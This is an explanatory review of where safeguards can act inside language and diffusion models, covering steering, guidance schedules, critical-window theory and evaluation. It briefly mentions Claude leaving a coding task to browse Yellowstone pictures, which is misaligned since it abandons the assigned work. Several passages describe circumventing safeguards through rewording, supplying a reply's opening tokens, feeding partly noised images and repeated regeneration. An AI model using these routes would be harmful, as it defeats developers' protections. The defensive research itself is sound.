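# Where in a generative process a safety intervention should act

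## How generators produce an output and where a safeguard can act

A generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, is a program that produces new text, images or other media after training on many examples. Developers add safeguards to prevent certain outputs, such as instructions for weapons or sexual images of real people. A model builds its output in many small stages, and a safeguard can act at any of them. The stage at which it acts is its *placement*. The same technique may block more of these outputs, or interfere more with ordinary use, at one placement than at another. Comparing placements requires some knowledge of what happens at each stage.

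### Generating text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Most chatbots write this way, from left to right.

Nearly all of them are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers, often several dozen. For each token the model keeps a running vector of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer on the token at position i as two additions:

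h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ(next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The first term added, attention, brings in information only from the token's own position and earlier ones. The second, the MLP, is a small network that works on one position alone. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so information that enters at a shallow layer stays available to deeper ones unless something cancels it. Models have different numbers of layers, so depth is easiest to compare as a fraction of the total.

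*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of the memory systems behind chatbots, describes two phases in answering a request. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one or a few passes and stores a key vector and a value vector for every token at every attention layer. In the second, decode, it generates one token at a time, using attention to draw on the stored entries for the prompt and everything generated so far. A safeguard that changes the model's internal state during prefill can alter these stored entries and so influence the entire reply without intervening again, but a change during decode can influence only what comes afterwards.

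One way to make such a change is *steering*, which alters the residual stream while the model runs and leaves its trained parameters alone. The usual form is

h → h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push. To find v, researchers commonly average the activations (the internal vectors) over two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other, a recipe that *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) summarises. If the groups are requests that a model refused and requests that it answered, the result is a *refusal direction*.

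For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) computed v at layer 40 and added αv there at every token position, which left half the network to act on the change. Decoding always took the most probable next token, so any difference between two outputs came from α alone. A run with α = 0 served as the control.

The effect of a given α depends on the length of the residual-stream vector, which varies considerably with depth. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that one fixed α could therefore be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. It instead scales the push to the current vector's length, using h + α‖h‖v, where v has length one, and tries values of α from 0 to 1. An experiment that applies the same raw α at every layer varies the relative strength of the push along with the layer, so its ranking of layers may partly reflect differences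 in strength.

### Generating images

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a real image, mix in random noise to a chosen degree and have the network predict the noise from the mixture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, write the mixture as

z = a·x + b·ε

where x is the image, ε the noise, and a and b set the proportions. Training reduces the squared error between the predicted and the true noise.

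Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. At each *denoising step*, the network predicts the noise in the current z. The sampler (the program that runs the steps) uses that prediction to estimate the clean image, (z − b·ε̂)/a, then moves to a slightly less noisy z. Samplers commonly take fifty steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a refinement from coarse to fine, in which structure and detail become more coherent as the noise decreases.

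The user's prompt enters through *classifier-free guidance*. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt c and one with a blank in its place, and the sampler combines them:

ε̂ = ε(z) + s·[ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

The guided prediction is the unconditional prediction plus a scale s times the difference that the prompt makes. With s = 0 the prompt has no effect, with s = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction for that prompt, and a larger s exaggerates the difference. Ho and Salimans write this as (1 + w)·ε(z, c) − w·ε(z), so their w is s − 1. A single network can make both predictions because training randomly blanks out the prompt some of the time. Stronger guidance improves the quality of each image but reduces variety across images.

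Putting a minus sign in front of s makes the formula push the sample away from c, which is useful when c is an unwanted concept. Because the sampler applies the formula afresh at each step, a developer can switch this push on or off at any step. Much of the work on safe image generation uses this control over timing.

Papers number the steps in opposite directions, so an "early timestep" can be at either end of the process. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) explains that diffusion papers put time zero at the finished data, whereas papers on flow matching, a closely related method, put it at the noise. The numbering also varies among diffusion papers. Ho and Salimans count their sampling steps upwards from noise, while Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, a paper on removing concepts from image models, count down from 50 to 1. The sections below convert all positions to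 the share of steps completed, with 0% at pure noise and 100% at the finished image. A change that begins at timestep 35 of a countdown from 50 begins at 30%. The same percentage can correspond to different amounts of noise, because models and samplers remove noise on different schedules.

### The choices open to a safeguard

Suppose a user asks for an illustrated guide to building a pipe bomb. A language model would write the text, and an image model would draw the diagram.

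A safeguard can first act *before generation*. A separate classifier or a list of forbidden terms can check the prompt and block it before either model runs. This check relies only on the prompt's wording, so a user who describes the device without naming it may get past it.

If the request reaches the language model, a developer can choose the *token position* at which to steer it. The safeguard can act on the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. It can also act on the first generated token, where a refusal and a helpful answer usually diverge, or on every token after that. Steering also requires choosing a *layer*. A change at a shallow layer can affect most of the network's computation, but the model may not yet have combined the words of the request into anything that resembles "instructions for a bomb". At a deep layer, the model has already combined them, but few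 layers remain for the change to affect.

When an image model generates the diagram, a safeguard can act at the *denoising steps*. Guidance away from weapons can start at the first step, start later, or apply only to some steps in the middle. Image models also have layers, so the step and the layer are separate choices.

The last place to check is *after generation*, when a classifier can examine the complete text and picture. By then the operator has paid to generate the whole output, and if the text was streamed, the user may already have read it. Checks on a partial output fall between checks before and after generation in both the evidence available and the expense.

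Developers can also choose where in the generative process retraining applies. Training that erases a concept from an image model can cover all denoising steps or only some, and training that teaches a language model to refuse can likewise cover all tokens or only some. Diffusion language models fill in many token positions over several denoising steps, so developers can choose both the steps and the positions.

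### Decided, detectable, changeable

People often justify placing a safeguard at a certain stage by saying that the harmful content "appears" there, which can mean three things. A feature of the output is *decided* once the process, left alone, will almost certainly produce it. If this happens within a short stretch, researchers call that stretch a critical window. A feature is *detectable* once some instrument can predict it. It is *changeable* for as long as some intervention can still alter it with acceptable drawbacks. Without that limit, every feature would always count as changeable, because an operator can always throw the output away and start again.

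*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), by Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, gives the clearest demonstration that these differ. They studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used image model, over 50 steps, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, few of them active at once. They matched features to objects and used those features to predict where each object named in a prompt would appear in the picture.

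At the first step, the predicted and actual regions already overlapped with a score of about 0.26, where 0 is no overlap and 1 is a perfect match. The prediction was rough, but at that point the model's own estimate of the image showed nothing recognisable. Accuracy levelled off by the halfway point, which suggests that the layout had mostly settled by then.

They then tried to change the image at different stages, dividing the process into its first 40%, next 40% and last 20%. In the first stage they could confine a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the picture. The same method failed in the middle stage. In one image they tried to move a large book, but it stayed where it was and a teacup in the target area became a second book. Pushing towards a cartoon look worked in the middle stage, where it changed the style and kept the layout. In the first stage it rearranged the scene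 without making it a cartoon, and in the last stage it altered only minor texture.

So layout could be roughly detected from the first step but changed only in the early steps. The layout tests covered three objects in one model, and the early interventions had to be strong, probably because parts of the network let information bypass the layer where the interventions acted. Another method might keep layout changeable for longer. The order of layout, style and texture is more likely to hold in other models than the exact percentages.

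Detection also depends on whether the detector examines the image or the network's activations. *VideoEraser* (2025), a paper on removing concepts from video generators, notes that early noisy images lack the detail a classifier needs to identify their content. Ho and Salimans add that a classifier for this task must be trained on noisy images, so an off-the-shelf one generally won't work. Both points are consistent with the Stable Diffusion result, where the early signal was in the network's activations and could not be seen in the image.

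Language models show a similar gap between detecting something and changing it, but across layers instead of steps. Galeone (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that from layer 5 onwards a single direction in a model's activations perfectly separated real entities from invented ones. But that direction was at about 83 degrees to the one that produces a refusal, so the two were nearly unrelated. One direction did work for both detecting and controlling a different behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in formatting marks. Galeone warns against using the angle to predict how steerable a behaviour is.

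*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared layers in three multimodal models, using emotions as the test case. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) detected emotion best at the last layer. Steering worked best about two thirds of the way up for joy and at nearby layers for anger and sadness. This may be partly because no later layers can act on a change made at the last one. The steering test used only 20 prompts with five random seeds each, and the effect for sadness was small.

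In some cases, steering gives no useful control at all. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in Gemma, Google's open model, for whether an earlier gain or loss was final or only on paper, but steering along that direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. None of these three experiments concerned harmful requests, but they are still good reason not to choose a steering layer by where a probe is most accurate. Probe accuracy is the right test for a monitor, which only has to detect.

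### Measuring success and damage

The main measure of safety is the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial requests that still produce the unwanted content. A classifier or another language model usually judges each output, and rates from different judges are hard to compare. A lower rate is safer, but a model that produces only gibberish also has a low rate, so the rate means little without a measure of side effects.

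Two measures are common for text. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Good test sets include requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *Benchmark accuracy* is the share of correct answers on a standard set of questions, for example in mathematics or general knowledge. A drop in accuracy after the safeguard is added indicates lost capability.

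For images, *FID* (Fréchet inception distance) compares a large set of generated images with a reference set. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector, and the measure compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. FID depends on the number of images and the choice of reference set, so it is safest to compare it only within one paper. Guidance that follows a classifier's gradient also resembles an attack on classifiers, and Ho and Salimans worry that it might improve FID partly for that reason.

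The *CLIP score* measures how well an image fits its prompt. The CLIP model maps images and text into the same vector space, and the score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's vector. Concept erasure aims for a high score on harmless prompts and a low score on prompts that name the erased concept.

The difficulty of a safety test depends on who designed the attacks and when. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on fooling image classifiers, defines an *adaptive attack* as one that the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. It also recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. For example, if one attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests and a second succeeds on 30 others, each has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60.

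According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores the defence. When the two perform about equally, the paper takes this as a warning that the adaptive attack was badly made, not as evidence of a strong defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on protecting Google's Gemini from instructions hidden in the material it processes, observes that many academic evaluations of language-model defences still rely on attacks that do not adapt.

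A safeguard's placement is among the first things an adaptive attacker would exploit. If the safeguard filters the prompt, the attacker can reword the request. If it acts only on the first generated token, the attacker can look for a harmless opening that leads to a harmful continuation. If an image service accepts a partly noised picture as its starting point, the attacker can supply one to skip the early denoising steps and any safeguard placed there. A fixed set of attacks written before the placement was chosen will include these moves only by chance.

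## When the content of an output becomes fixed

If a harmful feature becomes fixed within a short stretch of the generative process, a safeguard that acts later has to undo it instead of preventing it. To find such stretches, researchers use the *forward-reverse experiment*, in which they damage a finished output, let the model repair it, and check whether the feature survived.

To find when an image's content becomes fixed, an experimenter can add noise to a picture of a cat and run the sampler from there without a prompt. With a little noise the result is still a cat, but with a lot it may be something else. The noise level at which the results stop being cats marks the point in ordinary generation where "cat" becomes fixed. For text, the experimenter can cut off the end of a story about a cat and have the model write a new ending. If the cut removes the first mention of the cat, the new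 story may be about a dog.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection and then regenerated them. At low noise, the regenerated picture usually kept its class. About halfway through the noising process, the chance of keeping it dropped suddenly to almost the level of random guessing. Details changed more smoothly, and some remained after the class changed. One leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. A safeguard that changes the subject of a picture may therefore leave recognisable parts of the original subject.

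The attack described earlier, in which the attacker supplies a partly noised picture, amounts to the second half of this experiment. If the noise is below the threshold, the model will probably produce a picture of the original class.

Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, studied a model that generates small images in ten classes. Khilar stopped the generation of 320 images at 12 noise levels, restarted each 12 times with fresh noise, and counted a choice as settled once at least 11 restarts matched the original outcome. The choice between vehicle and animal settled at a median noise level of 2.4, and the exact class at 1.1. These levels fall about 60% and 70% of the way through that sampler's steps, so the roughly twofold difference in noise covers only about a tenth of the run.

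### One theory for images and text

*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) had already proved that such windows exist in diffusion models, but only for data made up of well-behaved, single-peaked groups. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) dropped that assumption and extended the result to left-to-right language models. The theory requires that the data be degraded in stages, each depending only on the one before, as when noise is gradually added to an image or tokens are deleted one by one from the end of a text.

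The theory treats the model's outputs as a mixture of groups, such as tabby cats, other cats and dogs. It follows one group, S_init (say, tabbies), inside a larger set, S_target (all cats). The variable t measures how damaged an output is, with t = 0 for a finished output, so generation runs from high t to low t.

To compare groups at a given t, the theory uses *total variation distance*, or TV. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. For a small error ε, two times matter:

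T_start = the largest t at which TV(damaged S_target, damaged rest) ≥ 1 − ε²

T_end = the smallest t at which TV(damaged S_init, damaged S_target) ≤ ε

Up to T_start, a damaged picture still shows whether it was a cat or a dog. From T_end onwards, it no longer shows what kind of cat. If T_end comes below T_start, regenerating from any t between them should turn a tabby into a random cat. Theorem 2 in the paper bounds how far the result can be from that:

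TV(regenerated outputs, S_target) ≤ ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2)

Here W is the share of the model's outputs that fall outside S_target divided by the share inside.

The proof bounds two errors and adds them. The first comes from starting with only tabbies instead of all cats. Beyond T_end, the damaged versions of the two groups differ by at most ε. Running the same process on both cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the regenerated pictures also differ by at most ε. The second error comes from using the full model, which can draw dogs, instead of a hypothetical model restricted to cats. The restricted model would return exactly the normal range of cats. The full model differs from it only to the extent that it might turn a damaged cat into a dog, and below T_start this adds at most ε·max(1, W)/√2.

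The range from T_end to T_start is a plateau on which the outcome of regeneration hardly changes. The *critical window* is the gap between two plateaus. Li and colleagues call the edge that generation reaches first T_before and the other T_after. Regeneration returns any kind of cat above T_before and a tabby below T_after, and the outcome shifts from one to the other in between.

W matters a great deal for rare outputs. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are harmful and the experiment tests whether they stay harmful. Then W is 99, and with ε = 0.1 the bound is about 7, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. Lowering ε to 0.001 reduces the bound to 0.07 but requires almost perfect separation between harmful and harmless outputs. As a result, the point at which the theorem can guarantee that harm is fixed comes later in generation.

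### Where the window falls in three examples

The simplest example has two round clouds of points, centred at μ and −μ, each with a standard deviation of one in every direction. The damage pulls both centres towards zero and adds enough noise to keep the spread constant, until the clouds merge. The edges of the window are

T_before = ln‖μ‖ + ln 2 + ln(1/ε)

T_after = ln‖μ‖ − ln ln(1/(2ε²))

With ‖μ‖ = 20 and ε = 0.1, T_before is 3.00 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 5.99 and T_after is 3.00 − 1.36 = 1.63. Moving the clouds ten times further apart, to ‖μ‖ = 200, adds 2.30 to both edges. The window then runs from 3.93 to 8.29, but its width is still 4.36 because ‖μ‖ cancels when one edge is subtracted from the other. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formulas.

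These edges are conservative. For ‖μ‖ = 20, the centres are still almost eight standard deviations apart at t = 1.63, so regeneration practically never lands in the wrong cloud. At t = 3.00 they are two standard deviations apart, and a point returns to its own cloud about 78% of the time. An inequality in the paper's proof would support a T_after of 2.31 instead of 1.63, so generation would reach the end of the window sooner. "Narrow" here means that the window does not widen as the problem grows, but it need not be a small part of the run.

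The masked-text example has two possible texts that differ at d positions. The damage masks each token independently with probability t. One visible token from a differing position is enough to tell which text it was, so the choice stays open only if all d are masked, which has probability tᵈ. The edges are

T_before = (1 − ε)^(1/d)

T_after = ε^(2/d)

For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, the window runs from 99% masked down to 63%. For d = 100, it runs from 99.9% to 95.5%. A model that revealed tokens in random order would fix the choice by the time it had revealed about 37% of the text when d = 10, and under 5% when d = 100. The choice between two texts becomes fixed earlier and more abruptly the more they differ. Language models that generate by denoising work in a related way and are covered in their own section below.

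When a feature of an output becomes fixed depends on the generative process as well as the content. Li and colleagues show that masking positions in a different fixed order would make the model settle them in the reverse of that order.

For a third example, suppose every reply to a dangerous request is either harmful or safe, and every safe reply opens with a refusal. Before the first token, there is no difference between the two kinds. After k tokens, a harmful reply has an opening that a safe reply would almost never have, so the window is the first k tokens. If an experimenter cuts a harmful reply back to "Sure, here is how" and regenerates the rest, the new reply will probably be harmful too. Regenerating the whole reply gives the model another chance to refuse.

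The window can also come later. In a computer-use demonstration, Anthropic's Claude stopped coding to look at pictures of Yellowstone. The two kinds of behaviour looked the same until the tokens that began the switch.

This account helps to explain a remedy for safety training that acts mainly on a reply's first words. Developers can train the model on *corrections*, replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Such openings then also occur among safe replies. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model recovers after a harmful opening is

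P(safe | opening) = w_s·p_s / (w_s·p_s + w_h·p_h)

where w_s and w_h are the shares of safe and harmful replies, and p_s and p_h are the probabilities of the opening within each kind. Suppose the shares are equal, and the opening begins half of the harmful replies but only one in 10,000 safe ones. The chance of recovery is 0.02%. If training raises the latter figure to one in ten and changes nothing else, the chance becomes 17%. The two kinds of reply now overlap for longer, so the window extends further into the text.

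The paper defines overlap by whether a safe reply could begin with the opening at all. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice the size of that probability matters more. The example also assumes, without measuring where the split occurs, that safe and unsafe replies separate in the first few tokens.

Li and colleagues did measure windows in other tasks. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, fill in five blanks with two options each, such as "pirate" or "ninja". They used this rigid format because estimating total variation for free text would take far too many samples. Across 10,000 generations, the probability of getting the same answers again jumped at exactly the tokens where the theory predicted the windows' edges.

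The pattern was less clear in free-form reasoning. The team took answers from three small models on seven sets of questions, cut each answer at a series of points and regenerated the rest 100 times from each point. They counted a window wherever the chance of reaching the original final answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 42% of Llama's answers had a window, as did 30% of Phi-3's and 17% of Qwen-2.5's, so most answers had no sharp turning point by this measure. Answers with a window were less accurate, by up to 73 percentage points on one set, though hard questions may cause both the errors and the jumps.

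### Switching the prompt partway

*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) tests how late a change of prompt can still add something to a picture. The researchers start the sampler with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen step, they replace it with "a realistic photo of an old person" and let the sampler finish. They then use a vision-language model to check whether the person in the picture is old.

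Repeating this for every step and 100 random seeds gives a *concept insertion curve*, which plots the probability that the concept appears against the step at which the prompt changed. Some base prompts produce the concept even without the change, so the team discarded seeds where this happened. If too few seeds remained, they also used guidance to push the base image away from the concept.

They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev on about 800 concept descriptions, placing each concept in eight contexts. Properties of the whole scene, such as season, weather, time of day and style, locked early. Age and gender usually locked in the middle, and accessories such as glasses later still. For accessories, the latest useful moments to switch, as shares of steps completed, were:

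| Model | 70% chance of success | 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% | 54% |
| SDXL | 47% | 59% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 47% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are rectified-flow models, which learn nearly straight paths from noise to image. Concepts generally became fixed earlier and more abruptly in these models. The timing also depended on the scene. The sampler could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, and medical scrubs to a hospital later than to a street. It had to add unusual combinations early. A start time that works for one model and set of prompts may therefore fail for another, even for the same concept.

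Removing a concept is closer to what a safeguard does than inserting one. The same team measured removal with *concept deletion curves*, starting with the concept in the prompt and taking it out partway. Removal generally stopped working much earlier than insertion did. The team still relied on the insertion curves because a run that begins with the concept in its prompt has already moved towards it, so the deletion curve reflects both that movement and the timing of the removal. Removals also differ from one another, since replacing "night" with "morning" swaps one alternative for another, while removing a hat puts nothing in its place.

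Those are good reasons for studying how concepts form, but they make the insertion curves a poor guide for safety. A user who wants a forbidden image will name or imply the concept from the start, and a safeguard has to deal with that head start. The insertion curves therefore probably overstate how long a safeguard can wait. The deletion test is also limited because it only removes the concept from the prompt, whereas guidance can steer the image away from it. Neither test covered violent or sexual content.

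The timing also affected the rest of the picture. Using 1,760 edited images, the team compared switches at points where insertion succeeded 30% to 90% of the time. Moving from the latest point to the earliest cut the similarity between original and edited image from 0.93 to 0.77 on a CLIP-based scale, and raised the match between the change in the image and the change in the prompt from 0.10 to 0.20. The team recommends points with 50% to 70% success as the best compromise for editing. A safeguard that failed on a third or more of requests would be of little use, so it would have to act earlier and change more of the picture.

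### From a window to a placement

Putting the safeguard inside the window is a natural next step, and Safety-Guided Flow, which the next section covers, builds on this idea for images. Theorem 2 cannot show which placement is best, because it describes regeneration by an undisturbed model and includes no intervention.

The best direct support comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*. They worked with DiT-XL, an image model that takes a class label instead of a text prompt. When they supplied the label "golden retriever" only between 30% and 80% of the way through, the model drew a recognisable one. With the label everywhere except that stretch, the result was much worse. Among short stretches covering a tenth of the process, the best one began about halfway through. That is also where the forward-reverse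 experiment put the change of class. (These positions are in noise time, which matches the share of steps only if the sampler spaces its steps evenly.)

This is good evidence that timing matters, but the successful window covered half the process, and the task was to produce a class rather than suppress one. The window was also different in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where the class became fixed very close to the start. A developer who copied the DiT-XL setting would have missed that window.

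Zhang and colleagues also found that the label changed DiT-XL's predictions most at about 80% of the way through generation, well after it had most influence on the finished picture. A large guidance term at some step is therefore weak evidence that guidance is useful there.

Other experiments are less clear. In *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (2026), interventions in one late window changed an image dramatically, while those in two earlier candidate windows changed it much less, but this was a comparison by eye with one baseline image. Khilar tried correcting the mix of classes in a toy problem during only part of the run. At one dividing point, correcting only during the noisy part achieved 79% of the full correction and correcting only during the cleaner part achieved 43%, so neither part was essential. Khilar's earlier experiment with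 an image model was too small to be conclusive.

When the class becomes fixed also depends on the sampler. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) compares samplers that add fresh noise at every step with deterministic ones, which add none. With enough fresh noise, the class stays undecided until a window in the middle of the process. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the class, so it is decided, in the sense used earlier, before the first step, though a new prompt or a push may still change it. For such a sampler, a forward-reverse experiment measures how much a noisy image reveals about its class, because the experiment itself adds the fresh noise.

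A window measured in ordinary use may not hold under attack. The theory takes the model's distribution of outputs as given, but an attacker can change that distribution by rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model, and the new distribution has its own windows. If a service lets users write the beginning of the reply, an attacker can supply the first k tokens so that generation starts after the window. The two-kinds example also assumes that no reply opens like a refusal and turns harmful later.

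A simpler problem is that users can try repeatedly. The forward-reverse experiment measures how often a feature appears, but a user who can press "regenerate" needs it to appear only once. If a safeguard placed in the window stops 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

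## Safety guidance during image diffusion: from the first step or after a delay

Developers can steer an image model away from unsafe content while it generates, without retraining it, but they disagree about when to start. Some wait until the model has roughly laid out the picture, so that harmless images change little. Others start at the first denoising step and stop before halfway. Most of the evidence for both approaches comes from versions of Stable Diffusion and from attempts to prevent nudity.

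### Safe Latent Diffusion and its warm-up

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced a method, usually called SLD, on which much later work builds. To the two predictions of classifier-free guidance it adds a third, for u, a fixed list of unsafe concepts such as "violence", "nudity" and "weapons". The sampler then uses

ε̂ = ε(z) + s·[ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ]

γ = μ·[ε(z, u) − ε(z)]

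The difference in the second line points towards the unsafe concepts, so subtracting γ pushes the image away from them. The sampler sets μ separately for each number in the prediction. It is zero unless ε(z, c) − ε(z, u) falls below a threshold, a test intended to pick out the places where the prompt leads towards unsafe content. Elsewhere μ grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a cap of 1. (The printed formula has a maximum where the text describes a cap.)

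γ stays at zero for the first δ steps, the warm-up period. Early steps settle most of the layout, so a push that begins later mainly alters details. Schramowski and colleagues warn that a large push at the start could transform the picture before the model has built much of it. They recommend a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps in a typical run of about 50, and never more than half the run.

The drawback is that unsafe content may already fill much of the picture when the push begins. To compensate, SLD adds momentum, a running average ν of earlier pushes:

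γ = μ·[ε(z, u) − ε(z)] + s_m·ν

ν(next step) = β_m·ν + (1 − β_m)·γ

The momentum average builds up during the warm-up, although the sampler does not yet apply it. If the first term of γ stayed constant, momentum would eventually multiply it by 1/(1 − s_m). With s_m = 0.3 and β_m = 0.4, the factor is 1.43, and nearly all of the increase would be in place by step 10. A run that has headed towards unsafe content from the start therefore gets a stronger correction when the warm-up ends.

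The team tested four settings on I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They measured FID on ordinary captions.

| Setting | Push begins at | Momentum s_m | Threshold | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 30% | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 20% | 0.3 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 14% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
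| Maximum | 0% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.76 |

Settings that start guidance earlier produce fewer inappropriate images and worse FID, but they also differ in strength, threshold and momentum, so the table cannot isolate the effect of timing. The weak setting, for instance, has the longest delay and no momentum to compensate for it. The classifiers also flag some harmless images, at a rate of roughly 9% by the team's estimate, so the maximum setting may have removed nearly all inappropriate content.

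### Why a negative prompt may need to wait

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, found a reason for delay other than preserving the picture. A negative prompt names something to leave out. It replaces the blank prompt in classifier-free guidance, which then pushes the image away from what the prompt names. They ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and examined its cross-attention, the part of the network that links words to regions of the image. Attention for "glasses" settled on a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was the negative prompt.

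Within a step, the predictions for the main prompt and the negative prompt do not influence each other. A negative prompt for "glasses" doesn't mention a woman, so its prediction cannot put glasses on her face until earlier steps have produced the face. Relative attention to unwanted objects peaked at about step 5, or 17% of the run, averaged over ten prompt pairs and ten random seeds. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off around step 10.

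Ban and colleagues think removal works by cancellation. When the predictions from the positive and negative prompts contain the same object in the same place, subtracting one from the other erases it. In a successful example, the negative prompt's attention reached a potted plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed one, it reached the right corner of the picture only at step 8, when the object was almost complete.

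Starting a negative prompt too early can even create the unwanted object. One prompt produced a picture without glasses, but when the team applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for just the first three steps, glasses appeared. Their explanation is that on a featureless background, subtracting a glasses-shaped pattern leaves a glasses-shaped mark, much as adding one would. Later predictions build on that mark, and predictions at neighbouring steps are very similar (cosine similarity of up to 99.5% over the first 25 steps), so the object keeps forming after the negative prompt is removed. A negative prompt that stays on continues to suppress the object. The risk is therefore in applying a negative prompt early and stopping it early, in a picture that would not have contained the object anyway.

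The team then measured how many consecutive steps of negative prompting it took to remove an object. In one example, starting at the first step required about ten steps and starting at the sixth required about four. After step 11, or 37% of the run, the negative prompt no longer worked. They chose to apply it from step 5 to step 15.

They compared negative prompting in this delayed window with negative prompting at every step, using 6,000 captions and five seeds for each. According to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can assess images, the delayed version removed the object 54% of the time and the full version 63%. According to human judges, the figures were 65% and 80%. (The paper's caption labels the two columns the other way round, but the ratio it reports between them fits only this reading.) GPT-4V rated the delayed version closer to the original picture in 83% of comparisons. Delay preserved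 more of the picture but removed fewer objects, which may suit someone tidying up an image but makes it a poor choice for a safeguard.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that a delayed start worked best, using a different method. In *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, they trained a vector that shifts the prompt's embedding (the numerical form the network receives) away from unsafe concepts. The same vector works at every step, so they could switch it on at any point. In a 50-step run, starting at step 15 gave the best results. Starting before step 10 altered the picture's content, and starting after step 25 had little or no effect.

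They judged this from example images and gave no attack success rates for the different starting points. "Best" here means a good balance between safety and resemblance to the original, and the right balance varied with the prompt. ANT, a retraining method covered in the next section, also concentrates on later steps.

### The case for starting at once

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, reached the opposite conclusion with a method, SGF, that pushes away from example images instead of a text description. For nudity, they supplied 515 unsafe images. At each step, SGF compares the model's current estimate of the clean image, x, with the unsafe images y₁ to y_N. It measures similarity with

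k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²)

which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The push comes from a *potential*, a function whose value the sampler tries to raise. Here it is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the distance between two sets of samples, with x as the only member of one set:

E(x) = k(x, x) + average of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/N)·Σ k(x, yᵢ)

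Only the last term depends on x, so raising E means making x less similar to the unsafe images. The direction of steepest increase is

∇E(x) = (2/σ²)·Z·(x − Σ wᵢyᵢ)

where Z is the average similarity and wᵢ is each unsafe image's share of the total. The sampler replaces x with x + λ∇E(x), which moves it away from a weighted average of the unsafe images most like it. If none is similar, Z is close to zero and the push almost disappears. Kim and colleagues show that two earlier methods, Safe Denoiser and Shielded Diffusion, use closely related pushes, with schedules their developers chose by trial and error.

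To justify a schedule mathematically, they borrow *control barrier functions* from robotics, where engineers use them to keep machines away from obstacles. A function h is positive for safe samples and negative for unsafe ones. With time s running from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished image), the sample moves according to

dx/ds = f + β(s)·∇E

where f is the model's own motion and β the strength of the push. The argument makes two assumptions about samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The push must raise h at a rate of at least a for each unit of strength, and the model's own motion must change h at a rate of at most L·|h|. The theorem then states that a sample reaches a safety margin m by a deadline s_c if

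exp(∫₀^s_c L ds)·h(x₀) + a·∫₀^s_c w(u)·β(u) du ≥ m

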